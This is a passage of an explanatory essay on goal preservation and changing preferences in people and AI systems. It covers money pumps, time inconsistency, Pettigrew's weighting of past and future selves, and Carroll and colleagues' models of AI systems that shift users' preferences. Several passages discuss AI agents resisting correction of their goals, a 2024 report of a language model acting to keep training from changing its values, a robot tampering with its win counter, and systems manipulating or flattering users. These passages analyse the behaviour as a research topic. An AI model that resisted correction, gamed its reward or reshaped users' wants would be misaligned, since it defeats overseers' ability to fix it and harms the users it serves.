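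These people know roughly which values they will acquire, whereas Knight's person knows only that the new values should be better. It is hard to see how an agent could work towards a final goal on those terms. The philosopher Steve Petersen explains the difficulty in *Machines learning values* (2020). To learn anything, a system has to compare how it is doing with how it should be doing, and correct the difference. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, learned in this way to value its queen, but it will still sacrifice the queen to win. To correct its final goal in the same way, a system would have to measure that goal against some further standard, which would then be its real final goal.

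Petersen replies that a final goal can be vague enough to leave the agent something to learn about it. He borrows Bostrom's example of a system whose goal is to realise whatever values somebody has written down and sealed in an envelope. The goal stays fixed while the system's beliefs about the envelope's contents change. Petersen treats Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* in the same way. Scrooge may have replaced the goal of hoarding money with that of spreading good cheer, or he may always have wanted happiness and been wrong about how to get it. Petersen is willing to say on either description that Scrooge learned a new final value by making his vague goal more precise.

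The contents of an envelope are settled before anyone opens it, but a person's idea of happiness may not be. Petersen discusses Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard, and imagines his scores on three objectives:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Until Raiffa settles the weights, he has no complete utility function to protect. Buchanan thought real decisions were possible only when the person deciding lacked such a function.

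In Petersen's view, such an agent seeks coherence. It revises whichever of its goals and beliefs will leave the least conflict among the rest, much as a couple planning a wedding move guests between tables until most people are next to someone they like. He suggests that coherence may then be the agent's one fixed and unlearnable goal. An agent that protected only coherence could still change its other goals greatly, since very different sets of goals can be coherent, and Petersen accepts that the system must begin with other goals to reconcile. He also warns of "thinkful wishing", in which a system that may revise its goals to fit the facts could come to want whatever is easy to get, and so gradually reach the hedonistic agent's perfect score.

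The argument for goal preservation still applies to an agent of this kind, but the agent would protect its way of revising its goals rather than the goals themselves. Such an agent might welcome Nadia's week on the farm and resist the hypnotist, even if both would leave it with the same concern for cattle. Someone who had watched its goals change several times could easily conclude, wrongly, that it would accept any change.

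### When the world turns out to be different

An agent can also lose its goal without anyone tampering with it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers systems whose goals refer to things in their own model of the world, or ontology. Suppose a programmer tells a system to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system later replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all. Its utility function then assigns no number to anything in the new model, and the system can't plan until it finds a way to translate the goal.

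De Blanc tests a method for translating an agent's goal from one model of the world to another on a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searches for a translation between the two models, in both directions, so that each predicts the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best translation it found matches the two ends with the old ends, and the new second and fourth places with the old second and third. It matches the new middle place with the old second and third places with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal still assigns a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else.

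The translation works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The middle place's value has no basis in the agent's original goal. It comes from de Blanc's method, which he describes as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

This is a difficulty for the claim that an agent will judge every change by its present goals. If the agent leaves its utility function as it was, the function no longer applies to the world as the agent now understands it. If it translates the function, it must choose between translations, and the old function can't be used to rank them. A person who has always wanted to please the spirits of his ancestors is in a similar position when he stops believing in spirits. He may keep tending the graves for his family's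 sake or give it up, and his original desire doesn't determine which. De Blanc thinks AI developers could learn from how people deal with such crises.

The system could avoid the problem by never improving its model, but then it would not be very capable. Its designers could also define the goal in terms of its observations, which keep the same form when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because observations only stand in for what the designers want to happen, and the system may learn to manipulate them. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose utility is the number in a register that counts its wins. The robot could increase the number directly, which is easier than playing chess.

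### Whether a capable system needs a fixed goal

In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why people who write about the dangers of AI assume that an advanced system would have a fixed final goal, when humans seem to manage without one. Omohundro argues that competition selects against the alternatives. Rivals can exploit an agent whose preferences run in a circle, as in the money pump, so a system that can redesign itself will look for such faults and remove them. If it removes them all, he argues, it will behave as if it had a single utility function.

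Bostrom's paper gives a reason to doubt that a system would make itself fully coherent. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that doesn't bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. The same should largely hold for incoherent preferences that nobody can exploit. Even a fully coherent system might not have a goal in the ordinary sense, as Shah's twitching robot illustrates.

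Humans are the only highly intelligent agents that have been observed for long, and the evidence from them is mixed. Omohundro cites the human appetite for self-improvement in support of his case. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his paper, objects that some people have no such appetite and that many reject high-powered careers. Omohundro must therefore assume either that AI systems would differ from these people, or that the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. The critique finds no real evidence in his paper for either assumption. However, people can alter their own brains only crudely, and as Bostrom observes, they often don't know precisely what their final goals are. They might guard their goals more closely if they could read and edit them.

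An agent can have reason to preserve its goals even if they don't form a single utility function, though. Suppose an agent values both paperclips and staples but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. It still has reason to refuse a change that would make it care about neither. Its goals leave the choice unclear only when a change would give up some of one for more of the other. The argument therefore still applies to such agents, but it supports weaker predictions about them.

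Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems that are trained, rather than programmed by hand, protect their goals from change. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported in 2024 that a large language model sometimes acted to keep training from changing its values. Omohundro predicted this behaviour, but it could have a different cause. Human writing includes many characters who stand by their convictions, and a model trained on it could behave like one of them without having worked out that a change would be bad for its goals.

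### Good goals and bad goals

The argument applies equally well to any goals, right or wrong. Designers who had given a system exactly the right goals would want it to guard them against accidents, vandals and its own mistakes. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would also resist if its designers got the first utility function wrong and later wanted to change it. This goes slightly beyond their theorem, which assumes that only the agent can change its goals, but the factory example leads to the same result. The agent will pay as much for a lock to keep out an engineer who has come to correct a mistake as for one to keep out a vandal, because it would lose the same number of paperclips either way.

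A system that learns its values while it operates faces this problem at every step. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that such a system needs some values to start with, because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. But most values would lead it to block any further updates. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent whose designers had built in a habit of trying unfamiliar actions, to help it learn, might also drop that habit if it lowered the agent's expected utility.

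Whether a system would resist learning what people want depends largely on whether learning replaces its goal or informs it about a goal it already has. Suppose an envelope says whether people want paperclips or staples, with equal odds, and a factory has enough wire to make 1,000,000 of either. One system values paperclips, but if the envelope is opened and says staples, its designers will make it value staples instead. Opening the envelope gives an expected 500,000 paperclips, while keeping it shut guarantees 1,000,000, so the system would prefer to burn it. A second system has had the goal of making whatever the envelope says from the start. It expects to make 500,000 of the right product if it guesses and 1,000,000 if it looks first, so it would give up almost half its wire to read the envelope.

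In the second system, goal preservation helps the designers because the system protects its goal of finding out what people want. The difficulty is now deciding what to write in the envelope, which in a real system means specifying what counts as evidence of people's wishes. The system would defend a mistake in that rule as firmly as the first system defends its goal of making paperclips. Even if the contents of the envelope were perfect, they might not stay right for long if the people who sealed it came to want something else.

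## Whether an agent whose wants change is irrational

Most philosophers and economists agree that a person's preferences at any one time should be consistent with each other. They disagree about whether a rational person's preferences must also stay the same over time. If they must, the growth of wants that Knight admired is a defect. Otherwise, we still need an account of how a person should choose when she expects her preferences to change before the results arrive.

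### Paying twice for the same ticket

The usual argument for constant preferences is a version of the money pump. Suppose Nadia has a ticket for a play on Saturday. On Monday she would rather go to a concert, so she pays a friend £5 to swap tickets. On Tuesday she prefers the play again and pays another £5 to swap back. She now has the ticket she started with and £10 less. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a similar example with tickets for two musicals, and points out that anyone whose preference between two outcomes reverses can lose money like this, whatever caused the reversal.

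In the more familiar version, the victim's preferences are circular. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), imagines an academic with such preferences among three contracts, and a dean who repeatedly sells her the same job offer. The dean can do this in one afternoon, whereas Nadia's friend has to wait for Nadia to change her mind.

Each of Nadia's trades was rational when she made it. On Monday the concert was worth over £5 more to her than the play, and on Tuesday it was the other way round. Together the trades still wasted £10, because on both days she would rather have had the play and £10 than the play alone. But she could have avoided the waste without keeping her preferences constant. If she had known on Monday that she would change her mind, she would have kept her money, because her £5 bought only a day's possession of a concert ticket. If she had no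 way of knowing, her loss was bad luck.

Foresight gives less protection to people with circular preferences. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on an agent who looks ahead, if the exploiter is persistent. As Levy (2014) notes in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, critics have also long pointed out that an agent can avoid exploitation without fixing whatever is irrational about her preferences. Nadia's foresight therefore doesn't show that it was rational to change her mind, but it removes one reason for thinking it was irrational.

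Pettigrew denies that being exploitable is a sign of irrationality. Nadia has no particular reason to expect a friend to offer her the right tickets at the right prices. Other preferences would have saved her £10 here, but none would have served her better in every situation. If she had preferred the play on Monday as well, she would have kept her money. But if Monday had been her only chance to choose, she would have ended up at the play with those preferences when she actually wanted the concert.

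This second point would also excuse the academic, who could say the same about any ordering proposed in place of her circular preferences. A test without an exploiter distinguishes the two cases better. If the dean offers all three contracts at once, the academic will prefer another one to whichever she picks. But Nadia can pick a ticket on either day without preferring another one at the time.

The money-pump argument also depends on nothing worthwhile happening between the trades. A man who pays to emigrate at 25 and pays to move home at 60 has paid for two moves and ended up where he started, but he has had thirty-five years abroad. The argument therefore supports having consistent preferences at each time and a reasonable amount of foresight, but not keeping the same preferences over time.

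### Strotz on plans that people abandon

Planning ahead is harder for a person who can predict that she will abandon her own plans. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz imagined someone who chooses the best way to spread her spending over the coming years, and asked whether she would still want to follow that plan later if everything turned out as she expected. He found that she generally wouldn't, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

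The cause is the way she discounts the future. In separate time periods, Strotz's formula for the value of a plan at date τ is

V(τ) = λ(0)·u(τ) + λ(1)·u(τ + 1) + λ(2)·u(τ + 2) + …

where u(t) is the utility of what she consumes at date t and λ is the weight she gives to a date according to how far away it is, with λ(0) = 1. Weights that depend on the calendar cause no trouble. If Strotz gives extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, he will do so in June and in August alike. Weights that depend on distance change as the date approaches.

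Suppose that on Sunday she can choose between a treat worth 8 on Monday and one worth 11 on Tuesday. She gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.4. On Sunday, Monday's treat is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 and Tuesday's is worth 0.4 × 11 = 4.4, so she plans to wait. On Monday, Monday's treat is worth 8 and Tuesday's is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, so she takes Monday's. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, she would have waited, because Tuesday's treat would have been ahead by 7.04 to 6.4 on Sunday and by 8.8 to 8 on Monday. Each of these weights is 0.8 times the one before. Strotz proved that a person of the kind he describes is certain to keep to her earlier plans only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that the weight she gives to a time t away is λ(t) = kᵗ for some number k.

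Her preference between the two treats reverses overnight, but by a fixed rule, since she applies the same weights on both days. Knight expected human wants to be less orderly than this. She also differs from the addicts in Becker and Murphy's model, who discount at a constant rate and so never regret their plans. Ainslie objects in *Dangers of Willpower* that such addicts would have no reason to buy disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink. Real drinkers do buy it, which suggests that they expect to want a drink they now hope to avoid.

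According to Strotz, a person who foresees the problem has two strategies. The first is to precommit, which means removing options from her future self or attaching a penalty to them, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Strotz took his university salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, though this meant giving up interest he could have used. He thought that many people joined savings clubs, or even the army, for the same reason. He believed that precommitment would be more common if people were sure of their future wants and opportunities, but because they are unsure, they also pay to keep their options open. The second strategy is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out.

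Strotz calls a person a spendthrift if they neither bind themselves to a plan in advance nor choose a plan their later self will follow. He saw nothing "patently irrational" in being at odds with one's later self, as long as one takes the conflict into account.

### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond gave the standard example in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). A man must decide whether to try an addictive drug. If he tries it, he will later choose between moderate use and addiction. Before starting, he scores moderate use at 3, abstaining at 2 and addiction at 0. Once he has started, he will score addiction at 3 and moderate use at 1.

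A naive planner sees that moderate use has the highest score, so he starts using. By the next choice his scores have changed, and he abandons the plan and becomes an addict. This is the worst of the three outcomes by his original scores.

A sophisticated planner works backwards, following Strotz's consistent planning. He knows that if he starts he will prefer addiction, so moderate use isn't really available to him. That leaves abstaining, which he values at 2, and addiction, which he values at 0, so he abstains.

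He does better if he can precommit. Suppose a doctor will hold his supply and give him only small doses, whatever he says later. He can then start safely and get 3 points instead of 2, so the arrangement is worth up to 1 point to him.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) for another possibility, which he called resolute choice. A resolute chooser decides on moderate use and then sticks to it because he decided on it. He gets the 3 without paying for a doctor.

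| Planner | What he does | By his scores before starting | By his scores after starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts and becomes an addict | 0 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Abstains | 2 | Never acquires them |
| Able to precommit | Starts under the doctor's control | 3, less the cost | 1 |
| Resolute | Starts and keeps to moderate use | 3 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general difficulty as a series of choices that serves a person badly even though each choice seems to serve him well. The naive planner is a clear example.

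Resolute choice looks like the best strategy in the table, but it is hard to say why the man should keep to his plan once he has started. He already has whatever he gained from starting, and he now scores addiction at 3 and moderate use at 1. If he keeps to moderate use because he cares about keeping to his plans, then 3 and 1 were not his true later scores. McClennen can reply that agents who keep to their plans do better overall. This reply is strongest when the later self benefits too. Suppose that after starting, the man would score never having tried the drug at 0. He would then prefer moderate use to abstaining both before and after starting, yet the sophisticated planner abstains. But if he would score it at 2, resolute choice leaves his later self worse off than abstaining would have.

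He may also overestimate his resolve, in which case he gets the same 0 as the naive planner. If his resolve will hold with probability r, starting has an expected utility of 3r, so he should start only if r is more than two thirds. Relying on resolve is unwise with addictive drugs, but it may work well enough for someone who plans to watch one episode of a series and go to bed.

The last two columns of the table rank the planners differently. The naive planner comes last by the scores he began with and first by the scores he ends up with. Most people would judge the planners by their earlier scores here, because they think of addiction as a kind of damage. That judgement comes from outside the example, and in other cases there is a better argument for using the later scores.

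### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit describes a case of changing ideals in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates in a few years. He has socialist ideals and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only if his wife consents. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

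The nobleman is precommitting, as Ulysses did, but Ulysses expects to be grateful to his crew as soon as the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, while the nobleman expects that he may go on wanting the land for the rest of his life. His wife may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the middle-aged man can't release her from it. As Pettigrew explains, Parfit held that a person can release someone from a promise only if he is closely connected, in memories, beliefs and character, to the person who received it.

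Strotz would probably have let the nobleman bind himself. He suggested that people should be free to do so if the restriction starts at least a couple of years later, because he thought a person deciding that far ahead could judge fairly between, say, himself in 1960 and himself in 1970. But deciding early only removes the pull of immediate pleasure. The nobleman faces a change in what he thinks is worth doing, and he is no more neutral about that change at 25 than he will be at 50.

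Many readers side with the young man, perhaps because they approve of his ideals. But if he were a reactionary who signed a document to keep the peasants off the land for ever, and then became a reformer at 50, few people would want his wife to keep the same promise. Anyone who answers the two cases differently is judging which preferences are better, not whether earlier ones take priority over later ones.

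The nobleman isn't irrational at either age. He has orderly preferences both as a young man and in middle age, and when young he foresees the change and acts on his forecast. If rationality required constant preferences, he would be at fault, but that requirement wouldn't determine which set of preferences he should have kept.

### Choices that change the chooser

People sometimes make choices that they expect to change what they want. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some of these choices can't be rational in the ordinary way. Her main example is having a first child. The experience teaches parents what it is like for them to have that child, which they could not have learned any other way, and it often changes what they care about most. A person deciding whether to become a parent therefore can't work out the utility of having the child. Paul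 also imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have become vampires recommend it, but the change may have altered what they value.

Pettigrew discusses one reply, which is to treat the unknown utility like any other unknown. Suppose a woman scores staying childless at 6. From what she knows of herself and of other parents, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that parenthood will score 10 for her and a 40 per cent chance that it will score 2. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so by this reasoning she should have the child. Paul objects that a person who makes such a choice based on statistics about strangers is not choosing authentically. She suggests choosing instead according to whether one wants to discover what the new life and the new preferences will be like.

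Statistics are a normal and sensible guide to other large decisions, such as whether to have an operation, so the charge of inauthenticity seems a weak objection to using them at all. A different problem with the calculation is that even if the woman knew for certain that parenthood would score 10, the 10 would be her score as a parent. Pettigrew writes that he spent more than ten years unsure whether to adopt a child. He valued the evenings with friends that he would have to give up, and he had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their children more. He knew fairly well how his values might change, but he didn't know whether to decide by the values he had or by the ones he might acquire.

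The same doubt applies to Callard's music student, although she works towards her new values deliberately and over a long time. In Bostrom's argument for goal preservation, an agent judges every change by its present goals, which would settle the question. Pettigrew thinks that people may also give weight to their past and future goals.

### A weighted average of selves

Strotz had remarked that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". Pettigrew, whose book came out in 2019, treats the person as a group whose members have to reach a joint decision. His method gives each possible state of the world a utility for each self that the person has in that state, and takes a weighted average:

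U(a, s) = α₁·u₁(a, s) + α₂·u₂(a, s) + … + αₙ·uₙ(a, s)

Here a is the option, s is the state, and u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of her past, present and future selves. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and can vary between states. She then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Pettigrew has the agent use her present probabilities, not an average across her selves, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true and her present beliefs already use all the evidence she has. Similarly, if one member of a group decides for everybody, the others can object to his relying only on his own tastes, but not to his relying on his own well-informed beliefs.

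Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has offers of work as a police officer and as a conservation officer. At present she scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5, because conservation leaves her a little more room to make her own decisions. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will score police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are. Suppose she gives her past selves no weight, her present self α and her future self 1 − α:

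Police: 3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

Conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

She should join the police if α, the weight she gives her present self, is less than 5/7, and choose conservation if α is greater. With equal weights, police work scores 6.5 and conservation scores 5. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.8, police work scores 4.4 and conservation still scores 5.

### Where the weights come from

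The answer in Aneri's case depends entirely on the weights given to her different selves. Pettigrew admits that there are few firm rules for setting these weights, and that those few are more moral than rational. The method can still settle some cases, since no weights would favour police work if she scored it below 5 both now and later. But people find such choices hard because their selves disagree, and the formula then gives no answer until they decide how much each self should count.

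The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother did hard manual work to pay for her daughter's schooling and later gave up her own interests to teach Roshni. The grandmother hoped that Roshni would go to university, and Roshni could reasonably count this in favour of going. Pettigrew argues that past selves also make sacrifices for present ones, so a person may give some weight to what their past selves wanted. This shows at most that giving such weight is permissible, not that it is required. Roshni's reason also seems to be gratitude to somebody else, and people rarely feel that they owe their younger selves such a debt.

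It can also be unclear whether a new self has appeared. A lifelong atheist called Bill is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and is only tempted to act against them, as a man who values his health may be tempted by a box of chocolates. Brenda, another atheist, converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. When she asks for a priest, she is acting on her real values. The distinction is plausible, and it would help with the potential addict, whose later scores might reflect only a craving. But Bill and Brenda make the same request, so to tell the cases apart an observer would need to know how each came to make it.

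Pettigrew follows Parfit and suggests giving more weight to future selves with whom one shares more memories, beliefs and values. These weights shift as a different self becomes the present one, so a person's preference between the same two futures can reverse. Aneri, a few days into her police training, prefers a future in which she has some freedom at work, but a few years later she prefers one with less. A clever enough person could exploit this reversal to make her pay for the same future twice.

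The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes a related objection to Parfit. People forget within minutes that they scratched their nose but remember a friend's news for years, so their connection to their future selves falls steeply at first and then levels off. If they discount the future to match, their discount rate will not be constant, and their preferences will reverse over time as Strotz described. Ahmed concludes that such people are irrational because others can exploit them. Pettigrew agrees that they are exploitable but denies that they are irrational, so his proposal depends on the same reply that defends Nadia and her theatre tickets.

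Giving every self a fixed, equal weight would prevent the reversals, but a woman of 20 would then have to count what she will want at 70 as heavily as what she wants now. Pettigrew thinks her decisions would no longer feel like her own. Giving any weight to future selves also rewards changes that simply make a person easier to please. In his example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of cancer at about forty, but the danger will have passed if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, yet almost nobody would take this as a reason to conceive now.

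### Whether different selves' scores can be compared

The formula adds Aneri's present 3 to her future 10, which makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. But the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as in the traveller's ranking of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, and a small change to the future scale can reverse the answer. Pettigrew says police work would eventually suit Aneri "very slightly better" than conservation suits her now, which sounds more like a 6 than a 10. With a 6, she should join the police only if her present self's weight is below 1/3, whereas with a 10 it could be up to 5/7.

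Economists have the same difficulty when they compare different people's utilities, and Pettigrew finds that their usual solutions fail here too. One solution is to assign 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. But then a man could raise the utility of eating lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse torture, because the torture would become his new 0. Another, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to ask someone to imagine being each person in turn and say which she would rather be. Paul's argument counts against this, because a childless woman may be unable to imagine caring about things as a parent does.

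Pettigrew's own solution relies on comparing differences. Aneri might judge that her liking for police work has grown by as much as the difference she used to see between a police career with vanilla ice cream and one with chocolate. Two such judgements are enough to fix the zero and the unit of her new scale. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them. That may be reasonable for an officer looking back after several years, but Aneri needs to make the judgements before she chooses, when she has never had the values she is trying to measure.

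Averaging can also give different answers depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, two friends, Maura and Noni, are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*. Maura would score a film about the president at 3 and one about politics in the city at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure that it is about the president. Her expected utility is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. Noni has the opposite tastes and the opposite guess, so hers is also 1. Both score staying at home at 0, so averaging their expected utilities favours going. But if the two possible films are treated as separate outcomes, the average score for each is −1, which favours staying at home. The same can happen between one person's selves. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. This gives a definite answer,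 but the person has to know in advance what they will come to care about.

In the case of the potential addict, the method leaves open how much weight his present self gets and whether his addicted self counts at all. If he abstains, his scores never change, and abstaining is worth 2 to him throughout. If he starts and can neither precommit nor rely on his resolve, he becomes an addict, which scores 0 for his present self and 3 for his later one. If the scores are on the same scale and his present self has weight α, starting is worth 3(1 − α), so the formula favours addiction whenever α is less than one third. Someone who thinks addiction should lose at any weight must leave the addicted self out of the average, and needs a reason beyond the man's present dislike of becoming an addict.

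## Which preferences an AI should serve when people's preferences change

Aneri and the potential addict had to decide which of their own preferences should count. Anyone who acts for somebody else faces the same decision, and may also be able to change what that person wants. For example, an AI assistant scored on its user's satisfaction can raise its score by fulfilling her preferences or by changing them to fit what she already has.

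### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and tells himself that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to question whether a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If a vineyard owner shares out the grapes and gives the fox none, the fox has lost nothing by his own preferences, because he doesn't want any. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he would never get them, so the owner would be defending the decision with a preference that the decision produced.

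The fox in the fable wrongly believes that the sweet grapes are sour. If he had lost his taste for grapes instead, he would be content without being mistaken about them. Elster called a want that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference.

Some adaptive preferences seem harmless or even admirable. A runner with a ruined knee takes up swimming, and after a year she would rather swim than run. She set out to adapt and is glad she did, whereas the fox stopped wanting the grapes without noticing the change. Philosophers have proposed both deliberate adaptation and later approval as tests of whether an adaptive preference deserves respect. Neither test is conclusive, because people often welcome a taste they acquired without noticing, and a hypnotist who can plant a want can presumably plant approval of it too.

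Zinke explains in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. She argues that the second sometimes seems morally right. For example, a counsellor may help a widower to stop wanting his wife back above everything else, because nobody can bring her back. A rule against ever changing people's preferences would forbid this. But a rule that counted only satisfaction would let a vineyard owner make foxes stop wanting grapes whenever that was cheaper than planting more vines.

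An AI system can learn to lower a user's standards instead of meeting them, even if nobody intends it. During training, the system tries many ways of acting and keeps those that score well, so it will favour lowering standards if that is easier than meeting them. It then fails Friedman's condition that wants stay fixed, because it changes the wants by which people judge its results.

### A decision process in which the person changes

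Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a user called Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food. To describe such cases, they extend the ordinary Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward one, which has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

As before, S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. The model adds Θ, the set of cognitive states the person might be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores every possible step. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so the system's actions can change both.

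A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person would score a step, such as a mood or a false belief, so θ can change without a change in preferences in the strict sense. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designers know every reward function and how each action affects the person. No real designer knows this, but the assumption makes their conclusions stronger, because better measurement can't remove any difficulty that remains under it.

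They call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Alice's case is ambiguous if refusing to order the food is best by her first reward function and ordering it is best by her second.

To say that a system influenced Alice, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy π with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step. If ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states Alice passes through, the policy influences her when

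P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive to influence Alice if every policy that scores best on it influences her. The definition includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, an objective that rewarded a system for acting unpredictably would count if unpredictable actions happened to change her. That seems right from Alice's point of view, since the side effect changes her as much as a deliberate plan would.

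The inaction policy is harder to specify for real products. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a news site chooses between clickbait and ordinary news. They treat showing ordinary news as inaction, but call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Inaction isn't neutral either, because if an assistant says nothing to a lonely teenager all evening, other websites may influence him instead.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

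Their main example has only two actions. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or leave him alone, which lets him return to his natural state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Scored by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

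Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. If it plans one step ahead, leaving him alone scores 10 and influencing him scores −100. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and influencing him twice scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and influencing him each time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so influencing him gives the higher total. In general, leaving him alone for H steps scores 10H and influencing him at every step scores 100H − 200, which is higher when H is at least 3.

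Each Bob also has a view about how the system should treat the other. Natural Bob would never want to see conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. He scores three steps of influence at −300 and three steps of peace at 30, while the conspiracy theorist would score them at 300 and −300 respectively. No policy is best for both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Most readers will side with natural Bob, but the scores can't explain why. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same structure. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energetic, she scores them at 100 and −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be too tired to want it. Many people would let the trainer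 nudge Diana and keep the conspiracy theories away from Bob, but a rule based only on the states, actions and scores must treat the two cases alike.

One could object that Bob's new opinions are false while Diana's exercise is good for her, and that the scores leave out this relevant difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might include it, but reply that designers can't collect all such information and that a system learning from real people could easily end up with the same numbers for both cases. A designer building one assistant for millions of people also can't write a special rule for each person.

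### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a designer might choose.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | What it does with Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores each step by his preferences at that step | Influences him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Scores every step by the preferences he ends up with | Influences him, even when planning one step ahead | Ignores all earlier objections |
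| Initial reward | Scores every step by the preferences he starts with | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Holds people to old preferences, and may still change them for the worse |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores each step by the preferences he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause bad influence |
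| Constrained real-time reward | Uses real-time reward, but forbids any policy that alters how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Forbids good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Scores only the next step, by his present preferences | Leaves him alone, but keeps influencing him if he is already a conspiracy theorist | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence |
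| Privileged reward | Scores every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Requires somebody to pick the set |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every possible Bob scores at least as high as inaction, then picks one that no other allowed policy improves on | Leaves him alone | Lets a single possible self veto everything |

The first three have rough counterparts in existing practice. Recommender systems that add up clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, often used for chatbots, trains a model to produce the kind of answer people prefer when they compare finished answers. This resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and one that wins them over by flattery may do as well as a correct one.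 Learning a user's reward function once and then training a system on it resembles initial reward.

A cooking game shows how maximising real-time reward and maximising initial reward can fail in opposite ways. A player can carry onions to the pots or deliver finished dishes, and she comes to enjoy whichever she does more. Each dish takes three onions, so a player who loves carrying onions has more chances to do what she enjoys. If she starts out liking only deliveries, a robot partner that maximises real-time reward has reason to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has reason to keep her away from the onions, in case she comes to like carrying them.

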